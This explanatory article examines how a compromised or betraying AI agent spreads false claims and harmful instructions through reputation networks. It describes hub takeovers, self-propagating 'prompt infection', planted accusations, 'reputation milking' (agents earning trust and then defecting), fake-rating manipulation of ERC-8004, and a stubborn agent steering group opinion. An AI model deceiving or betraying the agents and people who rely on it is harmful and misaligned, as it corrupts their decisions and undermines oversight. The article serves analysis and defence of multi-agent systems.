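# Trust cascades in networks of AI agents: how the compromise of one trusted agent spreads, and what limits it

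## What a trust cascade is

A trust cascade is the spread of harm through a network of AI agents, from one agent that others trust to agents that had no direct link with it. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf (it may run software, book services or spend money) and exchanges messages with other such systems. Agents that work together often choose whom to rely on by reputation, much of which they learn from other agents. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent with a high reputation. Other agents accept its false claims and harmful instructions because they trust it, and pass them on. When someone discovers the takeover, distrust spreads to the agents connected with it. Both kinds of spread count as trust cascades if they reach beyond the compromised agent's direct contacts. An agent also counts as compromised if no outsider controls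 it but it has begun to act against those who rely on it.

### Why agents take one another's word

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) points out that agents have become easier to build, and that shared platforms such as email and the code-hosting site GitHub bring the agents of different people and firms into constant contact. Together the agents can divide up a task and draw on expertise that none of them has alone. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines a multi-agent system by its agents' delegated authority over tools, their shared lasting memory and their messages to one another. Through each of these, one agent's error can become another agent's input.

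An agent begins to rely on another agent's word when it delegates a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), describes a chain in which one agent hands a task to a second, which hands part of it to a third. The first agent usually has no agreement with the third and may be unable to observe it. The second may also prefer not to reveal who the third is. The paper proposes that the second agent check the third's work, write a short report with a quality score, sign it cryptographically and send it up the chain. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that the report is true, so the first agent's knowledge of the third is only as reliable as the second agent.

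Checking also takes time and computing power, and trust saves both. Tomašev and colleagues propose strict limits and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents, and minimal intervention for agents with high reputations. This is efficient as long as the reputation is deserved, but it means others check least the agents whose compromise would do the most damage.

The problem is harder when agents do not know each other. Two widely used standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, let agents connect to tools and to each other, but according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), they cover communication but not trust. An agent can publish a description of its abilities, but even an honest agent may be wrong about what it can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) calls such a description a faithful report of a wrong self-belief.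 *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a tenant's agent that has to deal with agents from vendors it has never met. These agents run models whose origin it cannot inspect, so the best evidence it can get is a record of how they have behaved towards others.

However, an agent that earned its reputation through good work keeps that reputation after an attacker takes control of it. A takeover therefore involves two questions that the same paper separates: whether an agent is compromised, which belongs to computer security, and whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on, which trust models were built to answer.

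### Direct trust, endorsement and reputation

A trust score is a number that measures how much one agent, or the operator of the whole system, relies on another agent. It can rest on three kinds of evidence. Direct trust comes from an agent's own dealings with the other. An endorsement is one agent's statement that another deserves trust, which third agents may rely on. Reputation is a trust score pooled from many agents' experience and visible to others. *A Robust Model for Trust Evaluation during Interactions between Agents* (2021) uses all three. In its model, an agent first checks its own history with a possible partner, asks trusted contacts for recommendations if that history is thin or missing, and can also consult the partner's general reputation. The recommendations may come through a chain of agents, each with direct experience only of the next.

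Personal experience can conflict with reputation. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) illustrates this with two sensible remarks: "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The second speaker knows something that the public record lacks. Jøsang argues that personal experience normally carries more weight, but that without it, trust has to rest on what others report. A trust score alone doesn't determine what an agent should do, because the trust required depends on the situation. A person who refuses to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill may rightly use it in a real fire, although the rope is no stronger. Similarly, an agent with an excellent reputation may still not be reliable enough for a high-stakes task.

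Endorsement needs the most care because it requires two judgements. In Jøsang's example, Alice wants a car mechanic and Bob recommends Eric. Alice has to trust Bob's advice about mechanics, and on that basis she trusts Eric to repair cars. Knowing that Bob is good with children wouldn't help her make either judgement. Trust passes from person to person only under certain conditions, chiefly that everyone in the chain has the same purpose in mind. Jøsang adds that recommendations should be based on first-hand experience, because otherwise people can repeat an opinion until it gets back to its source and looks like independent confirmation.

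Many reputation systems assume that participants who do good work are also likely to report honestly on others. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), whose method is still a standard point of comparison, makes this assumption about participants who supply genuine files. It is plausible for ordinary participants, but an attacker who has taken over a reputable agent can continue to do good work while lying about everyone else.

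*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) models trust with two separate layers of links, one for endorsements, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and another for good and bad experiences. A new agent gets a starting reputation from the agents that endorse it, in proportion to their own reputations. Without this, a new agent would have no way to enter the network, but it also lets a reputable agent give a reputation to agents with no record. An agent that many others trust, or whose endorsements many others depend on, is a hub.

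### Two kinds of spread

The spread of corruption is the passing of false claims or harmful instructions from a compromised agent to agents that trust it. It does its work mainly before detection, because the receiving agents have no reason yet to doubt the source. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, describe how this could happen in a mobile phone network. One company's software tool recommends antenna and power settings, and another company's agent applies them. A faulty update makes the recommendations drift. The tool's owner notices and restricts the tool within its own systems, but nothing informs the other company, whose agent goes on applying bad settings at full scope. The three researchers, who work at Ericsson, give a simple estimate of the damage:

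B(t) = B₀ × (1 + r × (t − t₀))

Here B₀ is the number of network elements affected at the start, r is the rate at which agents call the tool, and t − t₀ is the time since the tool went wrong. At ten calls an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for three hours multiplies the number of affected elements by 31. The paper treats this linear growth as a lower bound, since each affected element can disturb others.

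Among language-model agents, harmful content can also copy itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Lee and Tiwari (2024) with the term "prompt infection" for instructions, planted in a message, that make each receiving agent pass the attack on. The infection may reach an organisation from another firm's agent by a path the organisation cannot see or control. It spreads more easily when agents follow instructions without thinking them over. Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions an agent follows this way its "zone of indifference", a term borrowed from the study of human organisations. In a long chain of delegation, agents with a wide zone pass instructions on without questioning them.

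Distrust spreads when agents become less trusted because of their connection with a compromised or accused one. This starts after detection or an accusation, and it can be justified. If a tool has gone wrong, tools that depend on it may also have produced bad results, so Sharma and colleagues lower the trust scores of those dependants. Wu and Konstantinidis send the penalty in the opposite direction, to the agents that endorsed the offender, to make them answer for their endorsements. The penalty shrinks at each hop (link in the network). Association alone is a weaker ground. Jøsang cites work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which members of a group inherit its reputation before anyone has judged them individually. Possible contamination is evidence about an agent's present state, but a penalty for a careless endorsement is a sanction and may fall on an agent that is working properly.

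Distrust can also spread to an agent that has done nothing wrong. If one agent rejects another's message as invalid, an auditor often cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore assigns blame to the link between them, and so to both agents. The paper proves that if a signature check fails and the network delivers messages unaltered, at least one of the two agents is malicious, but the other may be innocent. Over many interactions, the culprit should accumulate blame while an honest agent builds a clean record with its other partners. Until then, the honest agent is also under suspicion. Microsoft Research has seen both kinds of spread on a live test platform, where agents passed a harmful message from peer to peer and a planted accusation snowballed against an innocent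 agent.

### Why a remedy for one can worsen the other

The quickest way to stop corruption is to cut trust immediately and widely. Any agent that relied on the compromised one may already be repeating its claims, and those claims can keep spreading while someone investigates which agents are affected. But penalising agents before investigating also harms those that ignored the false claims or never received them. These wrongly penalised agents lose trust because of their connections, although their own behaviour has not worsened. The network also loses their work and has to reassign their tasks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a single failure could set off a series of reassignments large enough to overwhelm a market of agents.

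Slower penalties can instead leave an attacker in control of a working tool. The scheme of Sharma and colleagues gives each tool a trust score from 0 to 100 and moves it down through a fixed series of states. A trusted tool whose score falls from 80 to 20 drops only one step, to closer monitoring, where it keeps its powers. By default, it must spend 24 hours there before it loses the ability to change anything, and another four hours under restriction before the system shuts it out. The delay keeps a brief disturbance during planned maintenance from ruining a sound tool's standing. But if an attacker has taken over the tool, they can keep using it with its full powers for a day unless the operator changes the policy. These times are illustrative defaults. An operator could shorten them, but the system would then restrict more tools by mistake.

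Attackers can also exploit quick, wide penalties. If an accusation is enough to lower the scores of an agent and all its contacts, an attacker can disable a group of agents without compromising any of them. Requiring strong proof first would make this attack harder, but it would also delay the response to a real compromise. Better detection eases this tradeoff by allowing penalties to be both fast and narrow, but the tradeoff remains as long as operators are unsure which agents have been affected.

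### Where the theory comes from

Much of the theory on these questions comes from other settings. Kamvar and colleagues wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks and modeled their approach on eBay's ratings. Jøsang wrote about web commerce. Economists developed much of the mathematics of system-wide collapse for banks, where one bank's failure weakens its lenders. The designers of today's agents have been slow to adopt even the older work on software agents. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) criticizes current systems for having no mechanism to track reputation and trust.

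Most of the relevant tests with language-model agents date from 2026. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) has agents combine their own observations with other agents' testimony, weighted so that testimony cannot overwhelm first-hand evidence. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a stubborn agent with high influence and a central position could steer a group to wrong answers. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) put language-model agents through repeated negotiations in which one participant was a hidden adversary. The agents could form accurate trust scores, but without guidance on how to use them they did not do significantly better than agents that kept no scores. This is a reason for caution about applying the older theory to language-model agents, because they may not act on a trust score that a file-sharing program would apply automatically.

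### Seven agents

In a small example network, seven agents, H and A to F, work for one operator. The hub, H, endorses A, B and C, each with a strength of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A endorses D, and B endorses E, each with a strength of 0.8. No agent endorses F. The other six agents each trust H with a score of 0.8. The operator separately scores each agent out of 100, and all seven start at 85.

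| Agent | Endorsed by | Hops from H along endorsements | Trust in H | Operator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | – | – | – | 85 |
| A | H (0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 85 |
| B | H (0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 85 |
| C | H (0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 85 |
| D | A (0.8) | 2 | 0.8 | 85 |
| E | B (0.8) | 2 | 0.8 | 85 |
| F | nobody | no path | 0.8 | 85 |

The direction of the links matters. When A endorses D, A tells others that D deserves trust, but this doesn't determine whether D believes anything A sends. Among the same seven agents, the links showing who trusts H are therefore different from the links showing whom H endorses.

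An attacker now takes over H. The numbers in the table do not change at that moment. All six other agents trust H directly, so its false claims can reach any of them in a single hop. On discovering the compromise, an operator going by the endorsements would suspect only five of them: A, B and C, which H endorsed, and D and E, which are linked to H indirectly, through agents it endorsed. F has no endorsement to count against it, but it may also have acted on H's claims. The operator does not know which of the six have done so, and has to decide whose score to lower, by how much, and how soon.

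## How agents earn reputation and why it gathers in a few of them

An agent earns its reputation as its partners record how its work turned out and tell other agents. Some systems combine these reports into one score per agent, and there are standard calculations for each of these steps. When agents also use the scores to choose partners, trust tends to gather in a few hubs, which become the most useful agents for an attacker to take over.

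### Scoring an agent's own record

The simplest scores use only past outcomes. In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002, an agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones has a trust score of

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent's beta reputation score estimates the chance that its next outcome will be good. The score is the share of its past outcomes that were good, after adding one good and one bad outcome to its record, so an agent with no record scores 0.5. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the agent's record. The score is the mean of that distribution, assuming all success rates were equally likely before any outcomes were recorded.

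A more cautious score is the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it for high-stakes decisions. For other decisions, it uses the share of the agent's results that were correct, or 0.5 if the agent has no results yet.

| Record | Share of good outcomes | Beta score | Wilson lower bound |
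|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | – | 0.50 | – |
| 1 good, 0 bad | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The plain share gives an agent with one success and no failures a perfect score, while the Wilson bound gives it a very low one. But all of these scores change slowly once an agent has a long record. An agent with 99 good outcomes and no bad ones has a beta score of 0.99. If an attacker takes it over and every later job goes badly, its score falls below 0.8 only after 25 bad outcomes and below 0.5 only after 100, unless the system gives older outcomes less weight.

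A score also depends on which outcomes go into it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, compare two agents bidding to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, according to automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with 88% success, but also 30 security audits, 85% of which expert reviewers approved. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate record for each type of task and give more weight to outcomes that passed a stricter check. The second agent would win the job, even if the first had ten audits that only an automated scanner had checked. The paper proposes this framework but reports no experiments.

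*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* keeps an agent's reputation in each field completely separate. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 the first time it does medical work. This limits how far a compromised agent can carry its reputation, but it also leaves good agents with only a thin record in each new field. Agents can also still choose their jobs, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

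### Trust along a chain of endorsements

An agent that cannot see another's record has to rely on endorsements, often through several intermediaries. Pavlovic (2008), in *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust*, multiplies the strengths of the links in the chain and applies a penalty for each link after the first:

trust = ε^(n−1) × d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

Here n is the number of links, each d is the strength of one link, and ε is the penalty. Both d and ε are between 0 and 1, and an ε of 1 means no penalty. The chain counts only if the result reaches a chosen cut-off.

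In the example network, H endorses A with a strength of 0.9, and A endorses D with a strength of 0.8. Without a penalty, H's trust in D is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A penalty of 0.9 lowers it to 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. If the cut-off were 0.7, H would accept D in the first case and disregard the chain in the second. No chain leads from H to F, so H has no score for F, which is different from a low score.

Multiplication alone reduces trust rather slowly when the links are strong. After 20 endorsements of 0.9 each, 0.12 remains, which the penalty lowers to 0.016. Pavlovic justifies the cut-off by pointing out that long chains connect almost everyone. In a social network, about six steps link nearly any two people, so a system that accepted every chain could not tell a friend from a stranger.

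If several chains lead to the same agent, Pavlovic converts their strengths to a scale without an upper limit, adds them and converts the sum back. Two chains of strength 0.72 give a combined strength of 1 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.92. This is reasonable if the chains carry separate evidence, but if both endorsers got their opinion from the same hub, the calculation counts the hub's opinion twice.

The multiplication also assumes that H's 0.9 covers A's judgement of other agents as well as A's own work. If H based the figure only on A's completed tasks, it would not measure that judgement.

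### One score for the whole network

Chains give each agent its own view of the others, whereas EigenTrust, a method by Kamvar and colleagues, gives each agent a single score that applies across the whole network. It gives a report more weight if the reporting agent has a high score. The scores therefore depend on one another, so a computer starts with a guess and recalculates them until they stop changing.

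Each agent first rates its partners by subtracting bad outcomes from good ones, with zero as the minimum. It then divides these ratings by their total, so that they add up to 1. Every agent therefore has the same amount of trust to give, and it cannot help a friend by giving an absurdly high rating. The scores satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of scores, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of divided ratings. The entry in row i and column j is the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j.
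- Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t adds up what each agent receives from the others, weighted by the givers' own scores.
- p is a list of starting shares, which also add up to 1. It gives weight to pre-trusted agents, those that the designers have an outside reason to trust, such as the founding members of a network.
- a is the weight of these starting shares, between 0 and 1.

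The pre-trusted agents guard against closed groups of malicious agents that trust only one another. Without this protection, such a group could take in trust from the rest of the network and never pass any on, so its members' scores would keep growing. With an a of 0.15, 15% of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted agents in every round. Designers with no reason to prefer any agent can give all agents an equal starting share, but this rewards an attacker for creating fake agents. Seven fake agents added to a network of seven would receive half of the starting shares.

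In the example network, a is 0.15 and each agent's starting share is 1/7. The trust scores and endorsement strengths are the ratings. For instance, A rates both H and D at 0.8, so it gives half its trust to each.

| Agent | Where its trust goes | EigenTrust score |
|---|---|---|
| H | A, B and C, one third each | 0.408 |
| A | H and D, one half each | 0.137 |
| B | H and E, one half each | 0.137 |
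| C | all to H | 0.137 |
| D | all to H | 0.080 |
| E | all to H | 0.080 |
| F | all to H | 0.021 |

H's score comes from the other six, plus its starting share of 0.15/7:

0.85 × (0.137/2 + 0.137/2 + 0.137 + 0.080 + 0.080 + 0.021) + 0.021 = 0.408

If all agents start with equal scores, H's score jumps to 0.629 in the first round because nearly every agent's trust goes to H. It drops to 0.285 in the second round, after H passes most of its trust on to A, B and C. By the fifth round, it is within 0.01 of its final value.

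The operator gave all seven agents the same score, 85, so these differences come entirely from their positions in the network. F may work as well as A, but no one has endorsed it, so it keeps only its starting share. All but 0.021 of A's score comes from H. The choice of pre-trusted agents makes little difference to H's score. If the operator pre-trusted only one of the seven, H would score between 0.376 and 0.478, depending on which one. Pre-trusted agents limit how much reputation closed groups can gain, but they do little to lower the score of a hub that everyone really trusts.

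EigenTrust scores also rank agents without measuring how reliable they are. If H lowered its endorsements of A, B and C from 0.9 to 0.1, each would still receive a third of H's trust, and no score would change. EigenTrust treats good work as a sign of honest reporting, so F's trust in H as a source also gives H more power to raise other agents' scores.

Recent versions for AI agents try to account for subject matter. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a score for each topic and counts handing another agent a paid task as a sign of trust. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) instead bases an agent's starting share in each topic on its stake (here, the accountability or governance weight it carries in the network) and its scores in related topics. This makes it harder to gain reputation through fake agents and helps a good agent enter a new topic. It also gives a compromised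 hub a head start in topics where it has done nothing, which keeping the topics completely separate would prevent.

### Why trust gathers in hubs

The example starts with a hub already in place. Pavlovic's paper explains how one can arise among partners that all start equal. His model follows a shopper who tries out web shops, but he describes it as general. The shopper keeps a rating for each of J shops and repeats this procedure:

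1. Choose a shop. With a small probability α, try a new one and drop the shop with the lowest rating to make room for it. Otherwise choose among the shops already tested, with a probability proportional to their ratings.
2. If the purchase goes well, add 1 to the shop's rating.
3. If it goes badly, set the rating to zero.

Pavlovic proves that in the long run, under a condition on how often highly rated shops cheat, the number of shops with rating n is proportional to

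n^−(1+1/c), where c ≈ (1 − α)/(1 + αγ)

and γ is the probability that a new shop passes its first test. This is a power law. Suppose the shopper tries a new shop one time in ten, and 80% of new shops pass. Then c is about 0.83 and the exponent is −2.2. Shops with twice the rating are about 4.6 times rarer, and shops with ten times the rating about 160 times rarer. The same ratios hold at every level, so very high ratings are uncommon but do not die out.

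Reputation gathers in a few shops because of the first step of the procedure. The shopper visits a shop with a rating of 50 fifty times as often as one with a rating of 1, so the higher-rated shop gets fifty times as many chances to improve its rating. A shop that is lucky early can therefore build a large lead over one that is just as honest. Pavlovic thinks public recommendations work the same way, because customers mostly report on the shops a recommender sent them to. He expects networks of endorsements to follow a power law as well, but he argues this by analogy rather than proving it.

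Systems for AI agents may concentrate reputation further. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, agents with higher reputations earn more, and those below a minimum cannot take part in tasks. Chishti and colleagues propose ranking the agents for each task. If clients always chose the top-ranked agent, trust would concentrate faster than in Pavlovic's model, where lower-rated partners still get some of the work. If clients instead chose at random among all agents above a safe minimum, trust would spread more evenly, but they would give up some expected quality.

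Networks with such hubs withstand random failures well, because a random failure usually hits an agent with little influence. They are much more vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the target. In the example network, taking over a random agent captures on average one seventh (0.143) of all EigenTrust reputation, while taking over H captures 0.408. Pavlovic suggests making the general claim precise by building a random network in which the number of links per member follows the same power law. Such a network stays connected after many random losses but breaks into separate parts when a few hubs are removed. This reasoning applies to hubs that disappear, whereas a compromised hub stays in the network and other agents keep listening to it.

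### Betrayal and takeover

Pavlovic's theorem requires the chance of a partner turning dishonest to fall so quickly as its rating rises that some partners would never turn dishonest, however long the testing continued. If, from a rating of 2 upwards, the chance at rating ℓ is 1/ℓ², half of the partners never turn dishonest and the condition holds. If the chance is 1/ℓ, it still falls as the rating rises, but only one partner in n gets past rating n, so eventually none are left.

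Pavlovic assumes this condition and does not test it. The assumption is reasonable if honesty is a fixed trait, since most dishonest partners would give themselves away early and those that remained would mostly be honest. It is less safe if dishonest partners can act honestly for a long time to build trust and then cheat. In that case, Pavlovic finds, high ratings become exponentially rare and the distribution loses its long tail of hubs. For example, a partner with a 1% chance of failing each test, whatever its rating, has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row but only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000.

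He concludes from this that patient cheats, by destroying the highest ratings, make the network less dependent on hubs and later attacks harder. But the benefit comes only after each cheat has done its damage, and only if the victim notices and sets the rating to zero. An agent that does good work while giving false endorsements would keep its rating in this model, because the tests cover only its work.

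The paper mentions one piece of evidence against the condition. Benjamin Edelman found that web merchants with certain trust certificates were more likely to be unreliable than merchants without them. However, a certificate may reflect a careless issuer rather than a long record of good service, so the finding doesn't show how often highly rated merchants later turn bad.

An AI agent with a good reputation can become harmful through betrayal or takeover. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes a form of betrayal called "reputation milking", in which an agent behaves well to gain trust and defects when the stakes are highest. It also describes takeovers, in which someone manipulates a trusted agent while it is running, for example with instructions hidden in a text that it reads. Pavlovic's condition allows for betrayal, provided that it is rare at high ratings. But a takeover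 doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, and attackers may well prefer highly rated agents, in which case the risk would rise with the rating instead of falling.

Someone who plans a betrayal must first do honest work to earn a reputation, then loses that reputation and any deposit posted as a guarantee, so betrayal is worthwhile only if the gain is large enough. An attacker who takes over someone else's agent skips the work, and the agent's owner bears both losses. A larger deposit may therefore make owners more careful about security, but it doesn't directly deter the attacker.

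A betrayal and a takeover can look the same to other agents, because in both cases an agent with a long, good record suddenly does harm. After a betrayal, the agent's past endorsements are suspect too, since it may have given them as part of the plan. A takeover doesn't make endorsements from before the attack any less reliable, so an investigator who can establish when the attack began needs to question only what the agent did afterward.

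An agent can also change without an attack, when its owner sells it or replaces the language model that runs it. Its record then describes the agent as it was before the change. Hu and Rong recommend reassessing trust after a change of model or owner, or after a security incident, and putting agents on probation after major updates.

### What agent protocols use now

The main protocols that connect agents, several of which Hu and Rong compared in November 2025, make little use of reputation. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) prescribes no reputation system and relies on agents' descriptions of themselves and on ordinary security measures such as certificates and access controls. This suits companies that already know whose agents they are dealing with and can keep a list of permitted partners. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the first draft of a standard that adds a trust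 layer to A2A, describes A2A as operating within organisations and assuming that the agents on both sides trust each other.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, lets agents buy things for people. It centres on a signed mandate that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit or the contents of a shopping cart. At the time of Hu and Rong's comparison, it also relied on lists of approved participants. AP2 has no reputation score, but payment companies can feed disputed payments into their risk systems, which then work much like a reputation score. A mandate shows that the user gave permission, but not that the agent reasoned well or that no one had manipulated it.

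A more recent proposal, *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), also relies on certificates. A certificate authority would sign the template an agent is made from, so that others can check where the agent came from and which agent started it. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard.

ERC-8004, which went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain (a shared public record that no single party controls), does include reputation. It gives each agent a permanent identity and lets others post ratings of it. A third part, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use by mid-May. The standard can return the average rating from reviewers the user selects, but it does not calculate trust with the beta formula or EigenTrust, and it leaves anything more sophisticated to outside services. An earlier text of the standard, Ethereum's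 *ERC-8004*, limits ratings to between 0 and 100, requires the rated agent to authorise each reviewer beforehand, and anticipates that other services will rate the reviewers.

The deployed version is more open. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, without proof of having dealt with it. The rating can be almost any number, positive or negative, so a plain average is very easy to manipulate. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. The median cost of posting a rating was 0.27 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The services that were supposed to rate the reviewers did not exist yet.

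Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but not slower ones. To raise an agent's average from m to τ, an attacker posting only 100s needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. Most agents have so few ratings that, on each of the three blockchains, one more was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. The paper recommends using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction.

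*ERC-8004* also lets an owner transfer an agent's identity, which is a token, to someone else. The ratings stay with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without earning it. *AgentCity* forbids agents to buy, trade or transfer reputation. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, participants suggested verifying which language model an agent uses when a service depends on the model, and otherwise relying on reputation. They considered a register of incidents outside the standard's scope, since bad ratings would already cover failures. But ratings record that something went wrong, not whether the agent was incompetent, dishonest or under an attacker's control.

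Researchers disagree about how much a good reputation should allow an agent to do. Chishti and colleagues would give highly reputable agents more access to data and tools. Hu and Rong would use reputation to rank agents and decide how often to check them, but never to waive basic safeguards. The second approach takes more work because even excellent agents must keep proving themselves on risky tasks. But it protects better against a takeover, because an attacker who inherits an agent's reputation still has to pass the checks.

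### How concentrated reputation is among deployed agents

The best available data come from ERC-8004 and are counts of ratings rather than measures of trust. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports 173,473 registered agents on the three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had both a valid registration and a declared service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
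|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Average ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, fewer than 5% of registered agents had any ratings. Those that did averaged between 2 and 7 ratings each, while the most-rated agent had 1,552. Ratings were especially concentrated on BNB Smart Chain, where 76 reviewers wrote all of them. Twenty of these reviewers, whose accounts had first received money from the same source, wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. About 7% of the rated agents on that blockchain therefore received roughly three quarters of its ratings.

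This looks like the pattern Pavlovic predicts, but it probably has a different cause. In his model, good service attracts customers, who then add to the rating. Here, many ratings appear to come from coordinated accounts. The paper flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because they shared an original source of funds with other reviewers. A shared source suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Without the flagged ratings, 77.9% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings. The scores also don't appear to measure a stable quality of the agents. Among 159 agents rated on both of these blockchains, scores on one had almost no correlation with scores on the other (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

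The data are also a poor test of whether endorsements create hubs. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary user accounts gave most of the ratings and agents rarely rated one another, so the resulting network was sparse, with few clusters. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a working registry built on endorsements, but it holds only dozens of agents and endorsements, too few to show whether a power law applies.

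A small share of account holders owned most of the registered agents on two of the three blockchains. The top 1% owned 58.5% on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these owners are platforms that register agents for their customers. An attacker who gained control of such an account could take over many agents at once, even if none of them was a hub.

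## How one trusted agent can sway a whole network: a mathematical model and its tests

A compromised agent can mislead a network without breaking into any other agent, by repeating a false claim until the others accept it. How far the claim spreads depends on how firmly the other agents hold their own opinions and whom they listen to. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, by Samira Abedini, Sina Mavali and three colleagues, describes this process with a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 for groups of people. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release on the work, Abedini gives the example of an open network in which one provider sets up its agent to push the group toward the decision that provider wants. The agent sends only ordinary messages and doesn't change the other agents' instructions.

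### The update rule

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability it gives to a claim. In each round, every agent forms a new opinion:

b(t + 1) = γs + (1 − γ)[αb(t) + (1 − α)(w₁b₁(t) + w₂b₂(t) + …)]

- b(t) is the agent's opinion after round t, and b₁(t), b₂(t) and so on are the opinions of the agents it listens to.
- s is its first opinion, which it formed before hearing from anyone.
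- γ is its attachment to that first opinion, between 0 and 1. An agent with a γ of 1 never changes its mind.
- α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of its current opinion it retains.
- The w's are trust weights, which divide its attention among the other agents and add up to 1.

With a γ of 0.2 and an α of 0.5, an agent's new opinion is 20% its first opinion, 40% its current opinion and 40% other agents' opinions. An agent with a high γ keeps returning to its first opinion, whereas one with a high α and a γ of zero only changes its mind more slowly.

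As with the divided ratings in EigenTrust, an agent with only one contact gives that contact a weight of 1, even if it gives the contact a low trust score.

### Where an opinion settles

Once opinions stop changing, b(t + 1) and b(t) have the same value, b*. If P is the weighted average of the other agents' final opinions, the rule becomes

b* = γs + (1 − γ)αb* + (1 − γ)(1 − α)P

Collecting the b* terms on one side and dividing gives

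b* = (1 − ψ)s + ψP, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

Peer pull, ψ, is the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from other agents. The rest comes from its own first opinion.

Suppose a compromised hub holds an opinion of 1 and never changes it, while an agent that listens only to the hub starts at 0. Then s is 0 and P is 1, so the agent's final opinion is simply ψ. With an α of 0.5, its opinion develops as follows:

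| Round | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Final | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Most of the change happens in the first three rounds, leaving little time to intervene. If the agent chooses whichever of two answers it considers more probable, it switches to the hub's answer when ψ is above 0.5. At this α, that happens when γ is below one third, so a modest difference in attachment can decide whether the attack works.

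When γ is 0.2, raising α to 0.9 lowers the agent's final opinion from 0.67 to 0.29, because the agent gives less weight to the hub's opinion each round while the weight on its own first opinion stays the same. But when γ is 0, the agent's opinion ends at 1 for any α below 1.

To apply the same calculation to the seven-agent example, suppose each agent divides its attention as it divided its trust in the EigenTrust calculation, with γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5. C, D, E and F listen only to H and end at 0.67. A gives half its attention to H and half to D, and ends at 0.56. If D had ignored H and stayed at 0, A would have ended at 0.33. A's second source therefore protects it much less than it seems to, because D is repeating what it heard from H.

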